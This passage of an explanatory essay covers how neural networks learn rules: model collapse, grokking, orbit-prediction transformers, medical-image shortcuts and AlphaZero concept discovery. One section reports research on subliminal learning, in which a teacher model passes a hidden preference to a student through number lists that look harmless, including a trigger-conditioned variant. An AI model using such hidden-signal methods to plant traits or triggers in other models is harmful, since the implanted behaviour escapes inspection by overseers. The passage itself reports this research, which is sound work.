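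Networks can detect a patient's recorded race in chest X-rays, so the researchers checked whether this one was predicting pain by recognising race. Among patients of the same race, it still predicted pain better than the grades did. The researchers couldn't say which features of the knee it used. The standard grade and the other features that radiologists commonly measure accounted for 73% of the variation in its scores, and nobody has identified what accounts for the rest. The researchers hadn't tested the network on patients outside the original study, and most of the variation in pain remained unexplained.

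A noisy measure of the quantity of interest can be a better training label than an exact measure of something else. Pain reports are subjective, and the same knee may get a different score on a different day, but if those fluctuations are random, more examples will average them out. Adding more insurance claims will not correct for the fact that claims measure spending rather than illness. Training on pain reports also allows a model to find features that radiologists' grading scale omits. A network trained on the radiologists' grades can improve on individual radiologists, but not on the scale they share.

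The same choice between training on human decisions and training on outcomes arises in the Mecklenburg courts. A network trained on judges' decisions learns what judges do. A network trained on which defendants were arrested again could learn about risk directly, but only from defendants whom judges had released, because nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done.

### Rules that show only in rare cases

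Even perfect labels give a model no information about cases missing from its training data. If a kind of case makes up one in 10,000 of the training distribution, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. It takes about 30,000 examples to be 95% sure of seeing one, and learning usually takes many more, as the experiments with invented biographies showed.

Human experts have the same problem. A chick sexer who sorts 1,000 birds an hour will meet a type that occurs once in 100,000 birds about once every 100 hours.

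Rare exceptions are also hard to distinguish from labeling errors. Suppose a general rule has an exception in one case out of 1,000, and 1% of labels are wrong at random. In 100,000 records, about 1,100 labels will contradict the rule, but only about 100 of them will be true exceptions. A learner that ignores contradictory labels as noise will usually be right, but will never learn the exception. More records help only if the exceptions share a feature that is visible in the input, because the learner can then detect that nearly all cases with that feature contradict the rule.

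Adding examples therefore works best if they include more of the missing cases. The knee researchers tested this by removing every Black patient from the training data. The resulting network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grades did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grades, on average. The smaller range of patients gave the network less opportunity to learn what the grades had missed, even though nothing was wrong with the remaining labels.

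### Training on a model's own output

One easy way to get more examples is to have a model write them, but generated data can make rare cases rarer. For example, a model that has learned the true frequencies exactly might write 1,000 examples. A second model learns the frequencies in those examples and writes 1,000 of its own, and so on. A kind of case that truly occurs once in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from the first set. Once it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. The chance that it has vanished is about 73% by the fifth set and about 84% by the tenth. A kind of case that makes up 10% of the data will almost certainly survive all ten rounds.

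This calculation exaggerates how permanent the loss is, because real models do more than count examples and can give some probability to cases that were not in their training data. But low-temperature sampling speeds up the loss. If an output has a probability of 1% and its only alternative has 99%, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduces the 1% to about 0.01%. Lowering the temperature can let a model outperform its sources by removing their blunders, but it also removes their rare correct choices.

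Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on generated data first lose the rare parts of the original distribution and eventually produce nonsense. This is usually called model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the final model in such a series as producing homogeneous and often meaningless outputs.

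The main objection to their setup was that developers don't throw away their old data each time they train a new model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on generated data, but cites several studies in which keeping and accumulating real data reduced the damage. The counting example shows why. If half of each training set is a fresh sample of 500 real cases, the lost case has a 39% chance of reappearing in each round.

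Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that models drift from the original distribution if generated data fully replace the real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes that outcome. But *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving.

These results seem to conflict partly because they concern different kinds of failure. A model can avoid deteriorating from one generation to the next and still gain little from a growing dataset. Some researchers use "collapse" to mean that a model becomes useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for any model that does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A small share of real data may keep a model from becoming useless but still leave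 it significantly worse than that baseline.

Selecting the data carefully also helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a pool of 32,768 original images, 10,000 generated ones and 10,000 new real ones. A model trained on 40,000 images that a selection method picked from the pool did far better than one trained on 40,000 picked at random, and it also beat one trained only on the original images. The second result doesn't show that the generated images were useful, because the method could also pick from the 10,000 new real images.

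Generated data can be useful when something other than the model checks it, such as the rules of chess for AlphaZero or the proof checker for AlphaProof. A model that trains on its own unchecked text has no such correction, so its mistakes and omissions pass to the next model.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

People can check a dataset for wrong labels or missing groups, but some of what a model learns may not be visible in the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it on openly available models.

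The experimenter instructs a model, called the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as wolves, and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards answers that contain anything except numbers and separators. A second model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the instruction. In some cases, the student names the chosen animal as its favourite far more often than it did before training.

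The main condition is that teacher and student share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when both came from the same underlying model, but not when they came from unrelated ones. A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows why this might matter. Its number output is a + b, its fondness for wolves is b, and both parameters start at 0. Raising b to 1 produces a teacher whose number output is also 1. A student that starts with both parameters at 0 and trains only on that number will adjust them equally, because each affects the number equally, and will end with both at ½. Its number output then matches the teacher's, and its fondness for wolves is half the teacher's.

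Another student might compute its number as a − b. That student would match the teacher's number with a at ½ and b at −½, and would end up disliking wolves. In a real network, the effect of changing one parameter depends on the values of the others, so two networks with different starting values can respond differently to the same data. The toy model is only an analogy for these experiments, where the teacher's trait came from an instruction rather than a change to its parameters.

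Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained their students with LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a much smaller number of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. Before training, the student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in 1% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the model's parameters instead, the effect disappeared. Llama 3.1 models never showed it.

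This makes number lists an unreliable way to transmit a trait, but the effect is real. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. The fragility also makes the effect hard to predict, since developers choose settings like the rank for other reasons.

Someone who read all 10,000 answers would see only numbers, and would probably need the models as well as the data to find the signal. Nief and colleagues cite work that traced the signal to digits where the teacher and the student would have chosen differently. Hiding those digits during training removed the effect. Whether training on a list of numbers can give a model a love of wolves therefore depends partly on which model is trained and how, much as the usefulness of the hidden features in relabelled photographs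 did.

Inspecting the student afterwards can also miss what it learned. In one experiment, each training example began with a sentence telling the student that it was ChatGPT. When Nief and colleagues asked about animals after that sentence, 97.9% of the answers mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% when they replaced it with the model's usual introduction.

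## Whether the learned pattern is the intended rule

The training examples with a sentence telling the student it was ChatGPT fitted two rules equally well, "favour wolves" and "favour wolves after that sentence". Philosophers call it underdetermination when several rules fit all the available data but give different answers in other cases. It arises even when the data are clean and plentiful.

### Grue and quus

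The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) to show how easily rival rules arise. With 2050 as the cut-off date, an object is grue if it is green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the grue rule predicts that emeralds first examined in 2050 or later will be blue.

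Which rule looks simpler depends on the vocabulary a person starts with, so grue cannot be rejected just because its definition mentions a date. Goodman illustrated this with a second word, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before 2050 and green things not examined before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, otherwise bleen", and would find green artificial. Goodman's solution was that people are right to rely on words like "green" because they have a long record of use in predictions. A neural network has no such record, but its design and training method have a similar effect because they make some rules easier to express than others.

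Saul Kripke gave an arithmetical version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defined an operation called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

The two operations agree on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. For example, 12 and 30 give 42 either way. But 68 plus 57 is 125, while 68 quus 57 is 5. We can't tell from her past answers which operation she was using.

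Kripke drew the more radical conclusion that nothing in her mind settles the matter either, since any instruction she gave herself, such as "count the two heaps together", would need interpreting too. Many philosophers reject this, but the problem for machine learning doesn't depend on it. A researcher can always enter 68 and 57 and see what the model does, so in practice the danger comes from inputs that nobody thinks of trying.

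### Why a learner needs a preference

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) formalizes the problem. No learning method beats any other on average if any function could have generated the data, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*.

Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination of three yes-or-no features, and the training data give the labels for five of the eight combinations. The three missing labels can be filled in eight ways, so eight rules fit the data. Whatever a learner predicts for those three labels, it will get an average of 1.5 right across the eight rules, the same as guessing.

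A learner can beat guessing only if it prefers some rules to others that fit the data equally well. This preference is its inductive bias, and it helps only if the rules it favours are common in the world. More data leave fewer rules to choose from, but some choice remains unless the data cover every possible input.

The choice is harder if a learner sees only correct examples, as a language model mostly does. Krishnan (2025), in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, connects this to a theorem by the computer scientist Mark Gold. Suppose the true language is either some finite list of sentences or one particular infinite language that contains every such list. No method works in every case, because a learner that settles on the infinite language may be wrong if the true language is just the sentences it has seen, while a learner that always guesses the list it has seen will never identify the infinite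 language. A learner that also uses how often phrases appear is better off, because it can treat the long absence of "red big ball" as evidence that the phrase is incorrect.

### A bias towards simple functions

One natural preference is for simplicity. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) builds on an idealised learner that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. This learner considers every program that could have produced the data and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. If the shortest program for plus takes 100 bits and the shortest for quus takes 120, plus starts out about a million times more probable. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but it provides a standard for comparison.

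Neural networks are somewhat biased towards simple functions. In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues repeatedly set the parameters of a small network at random and recorded which function it computed. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow about 3 × 10³⁸ different functions. If all were equally likely, the same one would almost never have appeared twice, but simple functions came up repeatedly. A simple function comes up more often because more parameter settings compute it than compute a complicated one. Mészáros and colleagues also cite a finding that language models favour simple sequences even before training.

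But "simple" has to mean simple for the network. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues measured a task's simplicity by the length of a program for it in a language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Transformers tended to extend what they had learned to longer inputs when the task had a short program. Parity takes one sentence to state in English yet is hard for transformers, which illustrates Goodman's point about vocabulary.

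A bias towards simple functions also does not guarantee that a model learns the intended rule. It would favour plus over quus, but it works against any rule with real exceptions, such as a chick sexer's. Sometimes the simplest function that fits the training data is wrong.

### A network that learned to add

Modular addition is the clearest known case in which a network found the intended rule among a vast number of alternatives. To add two numbers modulo 113, a person adds them normally and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, since 126 − 113 = 13.

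Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no definition of addition. The number of ways to fill in the remaining sums has more than 18,000 digits, and only one of those ways is correct.

The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the other 70%, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and it also occurred in the larger of Song and Ye's models of modular division.

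The network had learned to add by turning numbers into angles. Imagine a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. Turning it 55 marks and then 71 more takes it once round and leaves it at 13, so rotation does the subtraction automatically. The network used five such dials, each turning at a different speed:

1. It converts each number n into cos(wn) and sin(wn), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
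2. It combines the coordinates of a and b to get those of their sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up the five results for each c and favours the answer with the highest total.

A single dial would leave near ties. The table shows the scores for 55 + 71 if all five dials count equally, comparing the correct answer with 21:

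| k | Score for 13 | Score for 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

At k = 14 the two answers are almost indistinguishable, but the other dials separate them clearly.

### How the researchers took it apart

Nanda and colleagues got the idea for this procedure after noticing that activity inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that the network's representation of the numbers used only six of 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those six.

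They then examined the parameters that turn the activity of the network's 512 internal units into scores for the 113 answers. These parameters consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and removing these patterns left less than 0.55% of the original in size. The researchers also measured how strongly the internal activity matched each pattern, and cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the results. In 433 of the 512 units, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the activity.

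All of this evidence is correlational, so they also altered the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its outputs made the predictions much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When they deleted only the ten patterns from the internal activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely. This is strong evidence that the network used the sines and cosines to calculate its answers.

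Once the researchers knew the method, they could look for it at earlier stages of training. They tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually built the trigonometric method and came to rely on it for the training sums, but its ordinary scores on both training and test sums barely moved. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. So for most of that time, held-out accuracy did not show that the network was learning the rule.

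Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, seems to cause the switch. The trigonometric method needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers, so weight decay favours it. The networks never switched without weight decay or some similar pressure, and weaker weight decay made them switch much later. With enough training sums, performance on training and test sums improved together.

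### What later work changed

Vikrant Varma and colleagues derived two predictions from this explanation in 2023. A method for adding uses about the same amount of the network's resources however many sums it has to get right, but memorising uses more with every sum. If so, a network that has learned to add should go back to memorising when researchers continue its training on a small enough set of sums. With a set of intermediate size, the two solutions should use about the same resources, and the network should generalise only partly. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that experiments confirmed both predictions, that researchers can produce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the starting parameters, and that grokking also happens outside arithmetic.

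*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, who found that networks can add in different ways and identified two methods, the Clock and the Pizza. In the Clock, the network adds angles, as described above. In the Pizza, it averages the two numbers' points on the circle. Pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract account of these variants.

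A Clock network and a Pizza network can give the same answers to all 12,769 sums, so telling them apart requires examining their internal computations. The same is true of the list of adjective pairs and the subjectivity scale.

The analysis also depended on the task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis of a tiny network took a lot of manual effort, and that larger models will need automated methods.

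### A model that predicted orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that is proportional to the product of two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. His law also applies to falling apples and tides. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn the underlying law.

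Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, wrote the planets' positions as sequences of coordinates, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next coordinates. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Over a single step, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet hadn't moved.

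To find out which rule produced this accuracy, they used a test they call an inductive bias probe. They briefly trained the model on a small new task whose answers depended only on the quantities in the intended rule, then examined its answers on new cases. If the model organises its inputs by those quantities, its answers on the new cases should depend on them too.

The probe is easiest to follow in one of their simpler examples. A walker moves left or right along a row of five places, starting at the left end, and the model sees only the moves. "Right, right, left" and "right" both lead to the second place. The experimenters assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each place, train the model on 100 labelled sequences and ask it to label others. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and calculate two scores:

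same-state score = how often two sequences that end in the same place get the same label

different-state score = how often two sequences that end in different places get different labels

They rescale both so that 0 means the model's labels are uninformative and 1 means they are perfect. They also ran the test on Othello, a board game in which the state is the whole board. The table includes an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one step at a time:

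| Model and task | Same-state score | Different-state score | Top predictions that were legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, five places | 0.78 | 0.92 | 100% |
| Transformer, five places | 0.48 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 99.9% |

The Othello model almost always predicted a legal move but did not reliably treat move sequences that led to the same board alike. Vafa and colleagues found that the model was more likely to treat two different boards as equivalent when they allowed exactly the same next moves, which probably explains the inconsistency. When they trained it to draw the board, the boards it drew were often wrong but still allowed the right moves. The model was trained to predict moves, and it learned roughly as much about the board as that required.

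For planets, the relevant quantities are masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The orbit model also did badly on this version of the probe. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force itself, and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its predictions on each of five random samples. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found a different formula each time, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the researchers applied it to a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

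### Objections to the orbit result

The five formulas show that no stable law describes the model's force predictions, but not that the model contains five laws. A formula-finding program always returns a formula, and if the predictions are poor, small differences between samples can change it completely.

The orbits may also have contained too little information. A small planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a star, but the force on it depends on that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two force readings from each test orbit in the training data, so that only the distance still varied along the orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does reveal the ratio of the masses, but the results were no better.

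The Othello results raise a doubt about the probe. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on it, so training on games hadn't raised either score. Yet the trained transformer was much better at learning to identify which player had more pieces, with 95.6% accuracy compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. It had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe missed. The probe does measure something real, however, because trained models with better probe scores tended to learn such tasks better.

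The most detailed objection comes from Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more alike to the model than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model's internal map of space was still poor, with points on a circular orbit appearing as four fuzzy clusters. A model that can't tell how far apart two objects are is unlikely to work out a force that depends on distance.

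They trained new transformers on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, adding some noise so that the models would learn to recover from small errors. They then tested whether a weighted sum of the internal activity could reproduce various physical quantities, measuring the fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect match. When the model could use the previous 100 positions, the weighted sum reproduced the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the previous two, the fit was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

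Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give both where the planet is and how fast it is moving. If the time step Δt is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a model given two positions has to compute something equivalent to the force. A model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

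On this account, the transformers with long histories had learned Kepler's rule, and nothing in the data favored Newton's. Liu's blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* compares this to catching a ball, which people do without knowing any physics. Liu argues that no single task can pick out one theory, and suggests training models on more varied motion, including chaotic systems where ellipses are useless.

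This explains the failure more than it fixes it. The researchers chose a history of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. The ellipse model predicted future positions more accurately than the Newtonian one, so anyone who selected models by accuracy would have kept the ellipse model. The new experiments were also simpler than the original, with one planet at a time and a central mass that never changed. Finding a quantity in a model's internal activity doesn't show that the model uses it.

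Building in more physics helps further. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravity from orbits. Their own claim covers only what models have done so far, and Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the team was not asking whether models could ever learn the underlying rule.

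### Shortcuts in medical images

A medical network that learns the wrong rule can miss a disease. Researchers call a pattern a shortcut if it predicts well on the training distribution but isn't the intended rule and fails elsewhere. A network can learn a shortcut even when all the labels are correct, so this is a different problem from training on costs instead of illness.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from the first system had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% from the second. A network could also identify which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal markers that staff place beside the patient. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone, with those from the first system rated as riskier, would give an AUC of about 0.86 on the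 combined images. The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems but 0.815 on images from a third.

Differences between patients could explain some of that drop, so the drop doesn't prove that the network relied on which hospital an image came from. But that information would have helped it make correct predictions in training, and would have helped just as much on held-out images from the same hospitals.

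Testing a network at a new hospital doesn't expose every shortcut it has learned. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which shows on an X-ray. In 2020 Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its AUC was 0.94 when the positive cases had drains and only 0.77 when they didn't. The patients without drains are the ones who most need a diagnosis. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so a test at another hospital could easily have missed this gap. The researchers found it by looking at untreated patients separately.

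A bias towards simple functions makes such errors more likely, because a metal marker or plastic tube looks much the same in every X-ray, while pneumonia varies from patient to patient.

### Extending half of a broken rule

Formal languages allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter knows every rule behind the data. Mészáros and colleagues trained models on strings such as aabb and aaabbb, which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and every a comes before every b. They then gave the models openings like bbaab, which break the order rule and so never occur in training. A model can still make the numbers equal by adding one a. If it does, it has extended the equal-numbers rule to strings where the order rule is broken.

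They tested five kinds of network on six such languages. Transformers did best on the four more complex languages, including those with matched brackets, but worst on one that looks easy, in which a string must start with b and contain an even number of a's. When the opening broke the first-letter rule, an LSTM still produced an even number of a's 86% of the time. Transformers averaged 45%, compared with 50% by chance, and their results varied widely between training runs.

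The LSTM and the transformer had almost identical losses on held-out strings in this language, 0.276 and 0.277. But the transformer often broke the rule about even numbers, including after ordinary openings. Most letters in these strings are random, so a model can break the rule repeatedly with little effect on its loss. The accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported each model's best result during training.

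When a model does extend a rule in this way, it isn't clear that the extension is correct. "Equal numbers, a's first" and "some a's, then as many b's" describe the same strings. The second description has one rule instead of two, so once an opening has broken it, nothing remains to extend. Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that their languages have several equivalent descriptions. They argue that a rational learner would follow the simplest theory that fits, and found signs of this in a transformer trained on the a's and b's. The transformer first learned to produce strings that obeyed the easier of the two rules, and only later narrowed these down to the actual language.

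The shuffled adjectives in BIG-Bench Extra Hard posed a harder version of the same problem, because a model had to drop a familiar rule and follow its replacement. Researchers are still finding similar failures in simple artificial worlds. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), which cites both orbit papers, examines the question in cellular automata.

### What each kind of evidence can show

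Held-out accuracy can be used to bound how often a model errs on cases like those it trained on. If it gets all of 3,000 randomly chosen test cases right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that distribution is below 0.1%. But this result is equally good evidence for every rule that agrees with the intended one on that distribution. For example, testing a million more sums of numbers below 57 would not distinguish plus from quus, because the two rules give the same answers for those numbers.

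An out-of-distribution test can distinguish the intended rule from a rival, but only if someone has thought of the rival and found a case where the two give different answers. X-rays from a new hospital test whether a network depends on recognising the hospitals it was trained on, and X-rays of untreated patients test whether it depends on seeing the drains used in treatment. Passing one of these tests is little evidence that the network would pass the other. A failure can also have more than one explanation. The orbit model, for example, may have failed because of how the researchers wrote down the coordinates. The inductive bias probe has the same limits. Researchers can use it to compare a model with a rule they propose, but not to discover which rule the model follows.

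Evidence from inside a model varies in strength. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a study of transformers trained on oscillating systems. The study set four criteria for claiming that a model uses a particular method, two of them correlational, one weakly causal and one strongly causal. Liu and colleagues showed that forces and ellipses can be read from a model's internal activity, which is correlational evidence. A network could record which hospital an X-ray came from without using that information in diagnosis. An interchange intervention, as in the study of subject-verb agreement, could show whether the network uses it. If swapping in another hospital's signal changes the predicted chance of pneumonia, the network is using the hospital.

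Even a successful intervention covers only the inputs and the parts of the model that the researcher tried. Nanda and colleagues could run their network on every sum it would ever receive, but nobody can test a model on every possible X-ray. An intervention also cannot determine which rule was intended. If someone proved that Liu's long-history transformer works by fitting ellipses, the model would suit an astronomer who wants to predict ordinary orbits, but an engineer steering a spacecraft would have to reject it, because each time the engine fires, the spacecraft enters a new orbit that doesn't fit its earlier positions.

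## Putting a learned rule into words

A researcher can test whether a model fits ellipses or computes forces only because she already knows about both. If nobody has stated the rule, she can try to extract it from the model's internal activity without deciding in advance what it will be, or, if the model produces language, she can ask the model to describe it. In either case, the result counts as a statement of the rule only if someone else can apply it.

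### Reading concepts out of AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. The researchers could look only for concepts they had first taken from chess theory. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that aren't in the theory. They published a final version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

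They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, called a concept vector. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiplied each number in the activity by the matching number in the vector and added the results.

AlphaZero's search provided the material. From any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. If the preferred line carries out a plan, the concept behind the plan should be more present at each step of that line than at the same step of a rejected one. For each concept, a program therefore solves this problem:

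make |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d| as small as possible, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here v is the concept vector, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity at step t of the preferred and the rejected line. Keeping the sum small pushes most of the numbers in v to zero, so the concept involves few of the network's units. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version has to require some minimum gap between its two sides. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

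After one move, a network with three units might have activity 2, 1, 5 in the preferred line and 1, 1, 6 in the rejected one. After the next move, the activity might be 3, 0, 4 and 1, 2, 5. The vector (1, 0, 0) scores the preferred line higher both times because the first unit is more active there, but so does (0, 0, −1), because the third unit is less active there. To narrow the choice of vector, Schut and colleagues also used rejected lines that branch off later in the plan.

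Most of the vectors the researchers found described familiar ideas or a single position, so the researchers filtered them in three ways. One was to use only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves, because a concept that separates those versions must have been learned late in training.

They also required a concept to be teachable. For each concept, they collected positions that satisfied its inequalities and found an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this snapshot, the student, on some of the positions and tested it on the others. In the examples they report, the student improved much faster than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates.

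The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions of activity in AlphaZero's own games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates would survive both steps. A high novelty score means that an idea is rarer in grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, but some grandmaster may still have thought of it.

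### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved puzzles from three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a definition for any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together.

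| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal's table also lists his gain as 6 points, which fits a total of 16 better than 15.

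All four improved, but the study is very small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too low, because any set of whole-number changes that fits those counts would have a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than the published figures imply.

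The players also solved different puzzles before and after. A random draw decided which puzzles came first, but with four per concept, one set could easily have been harder. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, so its move is usually good, but a player could have lost a point for a move that was nearly as good.

The most serious gap is that the grandmasters had no control group. After studying a dozen strange moves, a player may just start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas. For the student network, they did run a control, training it on random AlphaZero positions for comparison. Giving some grandmasters the same random positions would have shown whether the players were learning particular concepts or just getting used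 to AlphaZero's style.

### What the concepts look like in words

One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster developed White's bishop to a good square. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn advances to attack it, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position, so the detour helps White even though it seems to waste a move. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

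Anyone who plays chess can follow that explanation, but it covers only one position. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and several moves later offers a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues say that both puzzles involve using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. This description is probably true, but nobody could use it to solve the next puzzle, just as nobody could learn to cook a dish from "take it off the heat when it smells right".

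They admit that their descriptions may not capture the concepts. They also argue that a new concept may need a new word, because existing words refer to existing ideas and will make it sound like an old one. As a partial substitute for a description, they measured how each new concept relates to labelled ones. The concept in these two puzzles was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which narrows down its meaning but doesn't define it.

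So the grandmasters partly learned the machine's concepts without anyone stating them. They learned from examples and corrections, much as chick sexers do.

### Features in models of proteins

Most scientific models don't have a search that supplies good and bad plans to compare. Researchers often study what such a model has learned by training a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network, on the model's internal activity.

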